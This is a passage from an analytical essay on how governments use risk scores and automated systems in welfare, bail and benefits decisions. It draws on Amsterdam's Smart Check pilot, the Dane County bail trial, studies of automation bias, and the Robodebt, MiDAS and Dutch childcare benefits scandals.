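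A flag could harm a person even if it led to no penalty. Investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments could be late in the meantime. By the city's figures, more than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. If investigators had first telephoned to ask about a missing document, F would have been smaller and a lower threshold easier to defend. The right threshold depends on the procedure that follows a flag, but the analysts who set the threshold often have no say over that procedure.

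### Amsterdam's pilot

The city consulted widely before it used the model on anyone. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. City employees first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. Its comments persuaded them to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but its members objected to the project itself. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop, and that it was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), a notice of a 2024 article, accurately credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm but omits its opposition to using one.

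In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which is rarer, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

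The analysts then reweighted the training data. Among past cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse for the other cases. After this change, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew considerably. The gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew considerably. De Zwart warned that the model might still treat some smaller group unfairly, such as migrant women, even if migrants as a whole did no worse than others.

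The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 (the sources disagree about the months), and the model processed nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding the right ones. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

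Lighthouse Reports attributed the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised, but found the reversal harder to explain. Chance may account for part of it, since only some of the 1,600 applicants were flagged, and fewer were flagged wrongly. The figures should also be treated with some caution. The city ran the journalists' tests itself because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison. The Pulitzer Center, however, reports that a person reviewed the same applications.

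The project team wanted about another year to improve the model. Its manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that it was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but as of September 2025 the entry still included the claim that the model assessed applications better than staff and treated almost all groups more equally.

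The city did most of what guides to responsible AI recommend, and it found the problem in tests before using the model on all applicants. But it lacked an early political decision on what it was trying to achieve. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that the many protocols had obscured questions such as what kind of profiling is justified and what counts as bias.

### When a vendor makes the choices

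Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so the city could inspect and change it. Most American agencies buy their systems, and Mulligan and Bamberger argue that they unintentionally hand policymaking to vendors when they do. Purchasing rules exist to get a good price and to treat bidders fairly. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge a contract award, and federal law exempts contracts from the requirement that agencies consult the public on new rules. A vendor can therefore decide how many false alarms are acceptable without having to explain its reasons to anyone outside the company.

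Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could provide both the algorithm and a detailed account of its development. Most had no record of the problem the model was meant to solve. In Wisconsin, a defendant named Loomis challenged a sentence for which the judge had consulted COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The case reached the state's supreme court, but no court could establish how the software took gender into account.

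This evidence dates from before 2020, but more recent interviews suggest the difficulty persists. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven American cities, five of which could not develop their own AI. City employees could acquire free or very cheap tools without the usual purchasing checks, and they had little leverage over vendors who knew far more about the products than they did. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, mostly in large cities, and smaller places probably have even less expertise.

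Vendors can also keep a method in use after a government has dropped it. The Netherlands phased out a crude fraud scorecard nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that some municipalities kept using separate software with identical scoring. Governments can retain some control over the systems they buy. In Denmark, the company NNIT develops fraud models to the specifications of the public benefits agency, so the agency makes at least some of the choices. But outsiders have trouble checking those choices. When researchers asked NNIT about its contracts, the company cited confidentiality, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

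Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to design such a system as they would a new regulation, with expert advice, published reasons and public participation. They also propose "contestable design", meaning software that shows officials which settings involve value judgments and lets them change those settings. For instance, a vendor could deliver a product with no default threshold, so that the agency had to choose one before the system would run.

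### Written and unwritten thresholds

Defenders of scoring systems can reply that officials also use thresholds, but unwritten ones. A caseworker who sends an application to the investigators has decided that it looks suspicious enough, and her colleague may draw the line elsewhere. Neither could say how many honest people she is willing to have investigated for each error she finds. A written threshold applies to everyone, and critics can test it on past cases and demand a different one. Gemeente Amsterdam (2023), the municipal government, made a related point in a letter responding to the city's audit office, arguing that algorithms can help to give decisions a more uniform justification.

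Although Smart Check failed, it supports this reply. Because the city needed a standard against which to judge the model, it learned that its caseworkers were biased. Journalists could dispute the fairness measure because a definite one had been chosen. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

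But people can debate a written threshold only if the agency publishes it. When an automated system in Sweden assigned thousands of pupils to the wrong schools, the local government refused to release the code. According to Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* (2025), it argued that the plaintiffs had not proved they needed the code, which they could hardly do without seeing it. Even a published threshold may not help much. Few councillors could say whether 0.56 is too low, but most would have an opinion on how many blameless applicants the city should investigate to find one faulty application. An agency that wants a real debate has to ask the question in that form, early enough for the answer to change the design.

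The reply also assumes that someone will act on the comparison. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis found was biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

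## How a machine recommendation changes an official's decision

Amsterdam trained the staff who handled Smart Check's flags not to trust the model too much. The city was guarding against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Officials can also make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Or they may show selective adherence, following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, such as when a program rates an immigrant as a likely fraudster. All three can occur in the same office, and they are easy to confuse if researchers only count how often officials agree with the machine.

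### What the official sees

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail, a deposit paid to go free. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that began there in 2017, in which the judge was given a set of risk scores called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Court clerks looked up the person's age and criminal record and calculated the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula combined these scores with local considerations to produce a recommendation of either a signed promise or cash bail. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record used to calculate them.

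The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Sometimes the defence lawyer described the person's job and family, or the prosecutor added details about the incident. None of this went into the score, so the judge had some independent basis for disagreeing with it.

Some systems show the official a percentage and leave her to decide how much risk is too much, while others show a recommendation, which already contains somebody else's threshold. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. This is fairly sensible, since a middling score gives a caseworker little reason to change her mind.

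Whether an official sees the score before or after the case file may also matter. People who start from a number tend to adjust it too little as they learn more, which psychologists call anchoring. A caseworker who sees the score first may read the file as an explanation of it, whereas reading the file first gives her a view of her own to compare with the score. Moving towards the score can be reasonable, because it usually contains information, but it is a mistake when the score is wrong and the official had the means to notice.

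### From an estimate to a decision

In principle, a risk score improves an official's estimate of a fact (a factual premise, in Simon's terms) without changing how the official weighs that fact against everything else (the value premises). Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether this happens. They recruited 2,140 members of the American public online. About half considered criminal defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applicants for government home improvement loans.

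Some participants estimated the risk posed by each defendant or loan applicant as a percentage, while others decided whether to detain the defendant or refuse the loan. In both groups, some people saw a machine's estimate of the risk but no advice on what to do. Green and Chen separated the two tasks because estimating a risk would have made people think about risk when they decided. They used the first group's average estimate for each case as the risk that the second group perceived.

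In the loans task, seeing the machine's number lowered participants' average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their estimates more accurate. A simulation suggests they would have refused about 15% of the loans if they had weighed risk the way participants without the number did. The simulated refusal rate was instead 23%, about the same as without the number. When participants perceived a 30% risk, they had a 9% chance of refusing the loan if they had not seen the machine's number and a 19% chance if they had.

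In the bail task, by contrast, participants who saw the score became more sensitive to differences in risk. They were 6 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, but 9 points more likely to detain one with a perceived risk of 60%. In the simulation, this shift lowered the overall detention rate but widened the gap between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Participants didn't seem to notice any change in their reasoning. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

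If officials react in the same way, an agency that buys a score for its accuracy may also change how much risk the state will accept, and no legislator will have voted on the change. However, the loans result may have another explanation. The estimators earned a bonus for accuracy and the deciders did not, so the deciders may have given the machine's number less attention. They would then have kept refusing as many loans as before without becoming more cautious. The bail result is harder to explain this way, because the score did change whom participants detained. Green and Chen accept that laypeople in an online experiment are not officials, though they cite evidence that judges and financial professionals share many of the same biases.

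### Who gets the blame

An official can defer to a program without trusting it, simply because overriding it is dangerous for her. Suppose she thinks there is a probability q that a recommendation is wrong. If she follows wrong advice she will receive an amount of blame L, and if she overrides sound advice she will receive an amount O. If she cared only about avoiding blame, she would weigh the two mistakes in the same way as an agency that sets a fraud threshold, and override when

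q > O / (O + L).

If an official cares only about avoiding blame, and both following wrong advice and overriding right advice bring equal blame, she overrides as soon as she thinks the advice is more likely to be wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame, she waits until she is 80% sure the advice is wrong. Most officials care about more than blame, but the calculation shows how a conscientious person could approve recommendations she thinks are probably wrong.

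Agencies often make recommendations more work to override than to accept, without meaning to discourage overrides. The UK Home Office uses a tool that recommends immigration cases for enforcement action. According to documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officials had to give a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The extra work may lead even an official who fears no blame to accept a recommendation at the end of a long day.

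*Computer Says No* (2021), which deals with responsibility in organisations that use automated systems, reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and are less prone to automation bias. An official who must justify every decision has a reason to read the file, but if she must justify only her overrides, it is easier for her to accept the recommendation.

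Some mistakes are also more visible than others. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the newspapers may report it, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have behaved well. This gives judges a reason to detain people whatever the program recommends, and Green and Chen review American evidence consistent with this. In several places, judges overrode recommendations to release defendants so often that detention rates stayed much higher than reformers had expected.

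### Following the machine

Researchers in the Netherlands tested for automation bias by giving people a prediction of a teacher's performance together with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment with 904 people and a third with 1,345 civil servants gave the same result.

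This is good evidence that people don't defer to machines in particular, but weaker evidence that they don't defer too much in general, because participants may have given too much weight to both kinds of prediction. If a benefits claimant loses a payment because a caseworker trusted a bad score, the harm to the claimant is the same whether or not the caseworker would also have trusted a bad consultant.

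In research published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether human oversight prevents discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from a program. Some used a program that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. Participants followed the advice of both programs equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair program led to choices less biased by gender, although participants' own prejudices still had some effect.

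This failure is not very surprising, because someone who sees one rejected applicant at a time can't easily tell that the program rejects too many women. The bias only shows up across many cases. The participants also worked in business, where an employer's interests may count for more than they would in a public office.

Training and experience may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a sample from the United States Military Academy less susceptible to it than the general public. It also found that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, so the two may need different remedies.

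### Following it for some people more than others

In the second Dutch experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. Civil servants may instead differ from other citizens in this respect, and one experiment isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

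American judges have shown something similar to selective adherence. Green and Chen describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. In their own earlier experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen found that a score led laypeople to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

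The Dane County data contain weaker evidence of the same kind. The PSA does not use gender, but Imai and colleagues found that the judge may have become more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men the score rated as risky. They call this evidence only suggestive. If it is right, auditing the score for gender bias would not have revealed the problem, because the difference arose from how the judge used the score.

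### Rejecting sound advice

Measuring what officials lose by ignoring predictions requires comparing the predictions with decisions officials made unaided. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist, and his colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2018, using records of more than 750,000 arrests in New York City. They estimated that following an algorithm's predictions could have reduced crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% with the same number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 42% with no increase in crime.

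Such comparisons face the selective labels problem. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody can observe what that defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and his colleagues addressed this by comparing judges who heard similar cases but differed in strictness. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and asked which of them the algorithm would have jailed to match a stricter judge's jailing rate. The results are still simulations, in which no judge had to accept or reject the algorithm's advice. A judge may also have good reasons to depart from a prediction of crime, such as concern for a defendant's job or children.

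At Sweden's Public Employment Service, an algorithm recommended jobseekers for support programmes according to their risk of staying unemployed. Caseworkers could in theory have improved on its recommendations by choosing the people who would benefit most from a programme, who are not necessarily those at greatest risk. But an analysis found that when caseworkers departed from the recommendations, they were worse at picking out both the people at greatest risk and those who would benefit most.

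Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues studied decisions made while a technical fault caused the software to display some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

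The staff's decisions had moved closer to the software's recommendations after the county introduced it, so they had not been ignoring it. Their decisions also led to smaller disparities between groups than the algorithm would have produced alone. They knew what the caller had reported, which probably helped them notice when a score made no sense. The fault produced wrong scores for particular families, and such errors are easier to spot than a systematic bias like the one in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

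### The trial in Dane County

The Wisconsin trial is especially useful because it randomised real cases. Clerks gave the judge the PSA printout if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd. The early results cover 1,891 people. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations, both when the judge saw them and when the judge did not.

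| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points. The share of people who had to pay bail hardly changed, so the printout seems to have mainly affected which people had to pay rather than how many. When the judge saw a recommendation for cash bail, she followed it only about half the time.

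Whether the decisions became better is harder to establish because of the selective labels problem, but random assignment offers a solution. There are two ways for the judge to be wrong. She can release someone on a signature who goes on to commit a crime, or demand bail from someone who would have committed none. The trial reveals the first kind of mistake directly but not the second. However, the share of people who would commit no crime if released on a signature should be about the same in both groups. If the judge releases more of them, she must be demanding bail from fewer of them. It follows that

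change in error rate = change in share released who offend − change in share released who do not.

In Imai and colleagues' figures for new crimes, the share of all people who were released on a signature and offended was 22.4% without the printout and 21.3% with it. The share who were released and did not offend rose from 52.4% to 53.1%. The error rate therefore fell by 1.7 percentage points. By the same calculation, it rose by 0.8 points for missed court dates and 2.0 points for violent crime. All of these changes could be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. But the margin of error for new crimes is roughly 7 points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

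Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the PSA's recommendations automatically. The results were worse than the judge's, mainly because the county would have required bail from more people who would have behaved without it. Replacing the judge with a language model of the time also produced worse results.

The New York study made a different comparison, so its findings do not necessarily contradict this result. Kleinberg and his colleagues built a new algorithm from a large set of records and compared it with judges who jailed the same share of people. The PSA is a simple points system, and in Dane County its formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in only about 25%. Such a strict formula will do worse on an error rate that counts needless bail and missed crimes equally. Imai and colleagues likewise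 found the recommendations unnecessarily severe unless one considers a new crime very harmful. The score's poor result may therefore be due as much to where the county had set the threshold as to the predictions.

The Dane County trial also covered only one place. Researchers have since run another randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses its data to look for better rules for turning the scores into recommendations.

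### Reading an override rate

Few agencies run experiments, so critics often have to rely on how frequently officials override a system's recommendations. Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. According to press reports, officers accept its rating in about 95% of cases. Many people take this as proof that officers simply follow the system.

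The Spanish agreement rate doesn't by itself show how much VioGén influences officers. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases in which she saw it, but she would apparently have agreed in about 70% anyway. A similar comparison for Spain would require knowing how often officers would choose the same rating as VioGén without seeing it. If they would do so in 93% of cases, the system hardly influences them, whereas a rate of 60% would mean it influences them a great deal. Even then, they may be right to follow it if it predicts violence better than they do.

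An override rate does not show which recommendations officials reject. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each overrides 50. Both have an override rate of 5%, even if one office rejected all the wrong recommendations and the other rejected only correct ones.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
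| Sound recommendations overridden | 10 of 950 | 47 of 950 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 20 | 94 |

Office A has corrected most of the machine's mistakes. Office B would have made only 50 wrong decisions if it had never overridden anything. An agency that reported only its override rate would not show this difference. The example also assumes that every case has a right answer. When officials reject a recommendation because they weigh risk against liberty differently, somebody has to decide whose weighing should count before judging whether the override was correct.

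The influence of a recommendation is easier to see when the advice changes. In June 2017, the US immigration authorities altered a risk tool that advised officers on whom to detain, and it began to recommend detention much more often. Officers disagreed with the new recommendations only slightly more often than with the old ones, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. The people whom officers arrested had presumably not become much more dangerous at the same time. A new administration that favoured detention may explain some of the change, but the tool's recommendations very likely influenced decisions too.

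### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how much the officials knew. The staff in Allegheny County had the caller's story, and the Wisconsin judge had a police report and often a lawyer's account, while Green and Chen's participants had seven facts about a stranger. An official with little independent evidence has no good way to recognise a bad score, however alert she is. Working conditions also matter. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased people's reliance on decision support.

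Expertise does not have a consistent effect. The military sample was less prone to automation bias than the public, but Green and Chen cite other research in which experts made worse use of algorithmic forecasts than laypeople did. An expert's knowledge makes it easier to catch a mistake, but she may also be more confident in her own mistaken opinion. Some judges dislike the idea of a tool that could replace or monitor them, which may give them another reason to disregard its recommendations.

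The studies also measure different things. The Dutch experiment compared how often participants followed an algorithm and a human expert, so a participant who followed both equally often showed no automation bias, even if she should have followed neither. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. Green and Chen's participants became more lenient towards low-risk defendants and harsher towards high-risk ones. If officials reacted the same way, an agency could see almost no change in its overall detention rate and miss that different people were now in jail.

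Nearly all of this evidence concerns numerical scores, and much of the field data was collected before officials had language models. A language model can give reasons for its recommendation, which a careful caseworker could check against the file. She may also find a bad recommendation more convincing because it is well written. The problem is greater when she uses the same program to summarise the file. The staff in Allegheny County could resist wrong scores because they had information that did not come from the software. A caseworker who reads only the summary would not notice a mistake if the program had left out the document that contradicts its advice.

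## When officials no longer judge the individual case

An official who trusts a score too much still has the case in front of her, but in what Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy, the program's result takes effect before anyone has read the file. This is often harmless, and it can be an improvement because a program treats cases the same way throughout the week, but it matters a great deal when the program is wrong.

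A caseworker who misreads a rule harms only the people whose cases she handles, and her colleagues may read it correctly, but a program repeats its mistake in every case that fits the pattern. The program also returns an answer when information is missing, so the citizen has to supply evidence that an official would once have had to look for. If the citizen appeals, whoever hears the appeal may be the first person to read the file. Nobody reads it if the citizen doesn't appeal, which may happen because the letter went to an old address or because the citizen assumed the calculation was correct.

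### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared what people on benefits said they had earned with what their employers reported to the tax office. Because a mismatch does not prove an overpayment, officers picked the 20,000 or so most suspicious files each year and checked them. They then contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, made the employer supply detailed pay records.

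In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which would have taken more than 43 years at the old rate. It expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme, which the public came to call Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, explained in the overview of its report, reprinted by Tasmanian Times (2023), that the savings depended on taking the officers out of the process. A letter told the recipient to go online and explain the mismatch. If she did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the program spread that figure evenly over the fortnights of the period and calculated a debt from the result.

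This averaging was the central error, because the law bases the benefit on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. In a simplified version of the rules, a claimant can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit (the free area) and then loses 50 cents for each further dollar (the taper). For a fortnightly income y above $150,

reduction in benefit = 0.5 × (y − 150).

Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year and claims benefits for those 13 fortnights. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, and the program divides that by 26.

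| | 13 fortnights on benefit | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| What the program assumed | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | $0 | None, as she received no benefit |
| Reduction the program calculated | $425 | None, as she received no benefit |

The program claims back $425 for each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefit, or $5,525 in all, although she owes nothing. The scheme also added a 10% penalty to many debts, which would bring her bill to $6,077.50.

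The annual total in this example is correct, so an honest person would confirm it. Many did, and according to the commission they had no warning that the department would use their answer to raise a debt. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and it can favour the claimant. Someone on benefit who earns nothing one fortnight and $300 the next should lose $75, but averaging treats her as earning exactly $150 each fortnight, so she loses nothing. It mostly harmed people with irregular earnings, who are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of a year. Peter Whiteford, who examined averaging for the commission, pointed out in The Conversation that it suits students particularly badly, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

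### Proving that a debt did not exist

To contest a debt, people had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, but the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know that they had been on benefits. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would have to use the website.

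In pilots during 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. The department could therefore expect to base the other 60% of its reviews on averaging, and the resulting debts would probably be wrong, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. At the planned scale, about 520,000 reviews would rely on averaging. Nobody evaluated the pilots properly before the online system went live in 2016.

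Staff who noticed mistakes could do little about them. A whistleblower wrote in early 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the program's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided. If that is right, the department, which had already removed officers from most cases, also stopped them from using their judgement in the rest.

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where a person reviewed the government's decision and had the power to disagree with it. Tribunal members rejected averaging many times, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme ran until 2019. Each ruling concerned one person's debt, and the program kept making the same calculation for everyone else. The commission recommended that such rulings be published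 and that the department bring the important ones to senior officials' attention. An appeal system designed to correct one caseworker's mistake does not stop a fault in the rule itself unless someone is responsible for noticing that the appeals all concern the same problem.

### What the people in charge knew

Robodebt resulted from many judgements by officials and ministers, most of them about savings, rather than from a machine overriding their decisions. In 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging people's income might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, officials had prepared a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

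According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission nevertheless called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". The two findings are compatible because people were responsible for the illegality, while automation made it possible to apply an illegal calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. Officers had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the figure was right.

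The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. Scott Morrison, who had approved the idea as social services minister, apologised as prime minister in June 2020, according to a summary of the affair by Australia's financial regulator (APRA, 2024). In September 2025 a later government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval (TRT World, *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*). The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, well above what the scheme was supposed to save. Money could not make good every loss, as the commission knew of several people who had killed themselves after the department claimed debts from them.

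In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on six people whom the Robodebt royal commission had referred to it. According to its *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. One of the two had intentionally misled other officials during the preparation of the Cabinet submission. The other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry that might have ended the scheme. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, prosecutions are unlikely, partly because evidence that investigators compelled people to give cannot be used against those people in a criminal trial.

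### Fraud findings in Michigan

Robodebt was used to claim that people owed money, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency let a program called MiDAS decide that claimants had lied. The agency was under heavy financial pressure when it introduced MiDAS in October 2013. In 2010, after unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3%, the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan, 2024).

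MiDAS made 53,633 findings of fraud in under two years, and when the state reviewed some of them it found 93% to be wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 93% applies to findings that no person had checked, though people often quote it as the error rate of the whole system. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports more than 20,000 confirmed false findings out of about 50,000, and the count of false findings was likely to rise as the state reviewed more cases. According to the state auditor, only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, but that figure covers only people who appealed, and innocent people probably appeal more often than guilty ones.

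A mismatch between two records may show that somebody was overpaid, but it can't show that she meant to deceive anyone, which can be established only by hearing her explanation. MiDAS treated a disputed fact about a person's state of mind as if records could settle it. In a federal lawsuit, claimants also alleged that it spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread a year's.

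Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the program's conclusions and that large penalties had been imposed automatically. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports an auditor's finding that many people could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly. Bridge Michigan also reports that the agency was taking a quarter of the pay of Jason Doss, a Ford worker, and continued after a federal judge ordered it to suspend collection. It took more than $14,000 from him in all.

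The state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to people whose money it had seized, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. The lawyers' list named about 8,100 people, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, for an average of less than $2,500 each before legal fees. Most of the roughly 40,000 people the system had accused were not eligible, in part because the settlement covered only seizures on or after 9 March 2015.

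### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, by contrast, officials and judges looked at many of the cases, but tens of thousands of families still suffered. The tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and settled the accounts later. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share had to return the benefit for the entire year. For example, a parent who received €10,000 but could document only €1,200 of her €1,500 share would have to repay the full €10,000.

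Officials believed that the law, which contained no general exception for hardship, required this. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld their reading for years, until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

From 2013 the authority also used a machine-learning risk model to pick applications for officials to check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials did not know why the model had picked a particular application. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

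The model selected families for checks, and the all-or-nothing rule set how much they had to repay for a missing receipt. Most of the financial ruin came from the rule, though the model partly determined who suffered it. If the authority had chosen files at random but kept the rule, it would still have ruined the families it caught, though fewer of them would have been foreign nationals. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the missing share, foreign parents would have faced more checks than others, which is a serious wrong, but most of their bills would have been small.

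Officials also made some of the selections themselves. In the best-known group of cases, a team suspected a childminding agency of fraud in 2014 and decided, without direction from any program, to treat all its clients as suspects. The team stopped the benefits of about 300 families without establishing that each of them had done anything wrong.

The scandal is therefore a poor example of machines displacing human judgement. The score did replace human judgement about whom to suspect, and it hid the part that nationality played. But at nearly every later stage a person could have asked whether €10,000 was a sensible penalty for a €300 gap, and most of these people concluded that the law left them no choice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax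 authority and ministers. The government resigned the following month. Returning each case to an official would have done little for these parents if the official had to apply the same rule.

### Payments that nobody has to claim

Automation can also remove a burden from citizens. In Austria, parents used to apply for the family allowance, a monthly payment for each child. Since May 2015 the hospital's report of a birth has gone through the civil register to the tax office, whose software checks whether the family qualifies. If the records show that it does, the office pays and sends the parents a letter. If something is missing, such as a bank account number, the office asks for it. The government estimated that parents would save about 39,000 hours a year, or roughly half an hour per birth. That is a small saving for each family, but it comes in the weeks after a birth. The allowance also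 reaches parents who don't know about it or struggle with forms.

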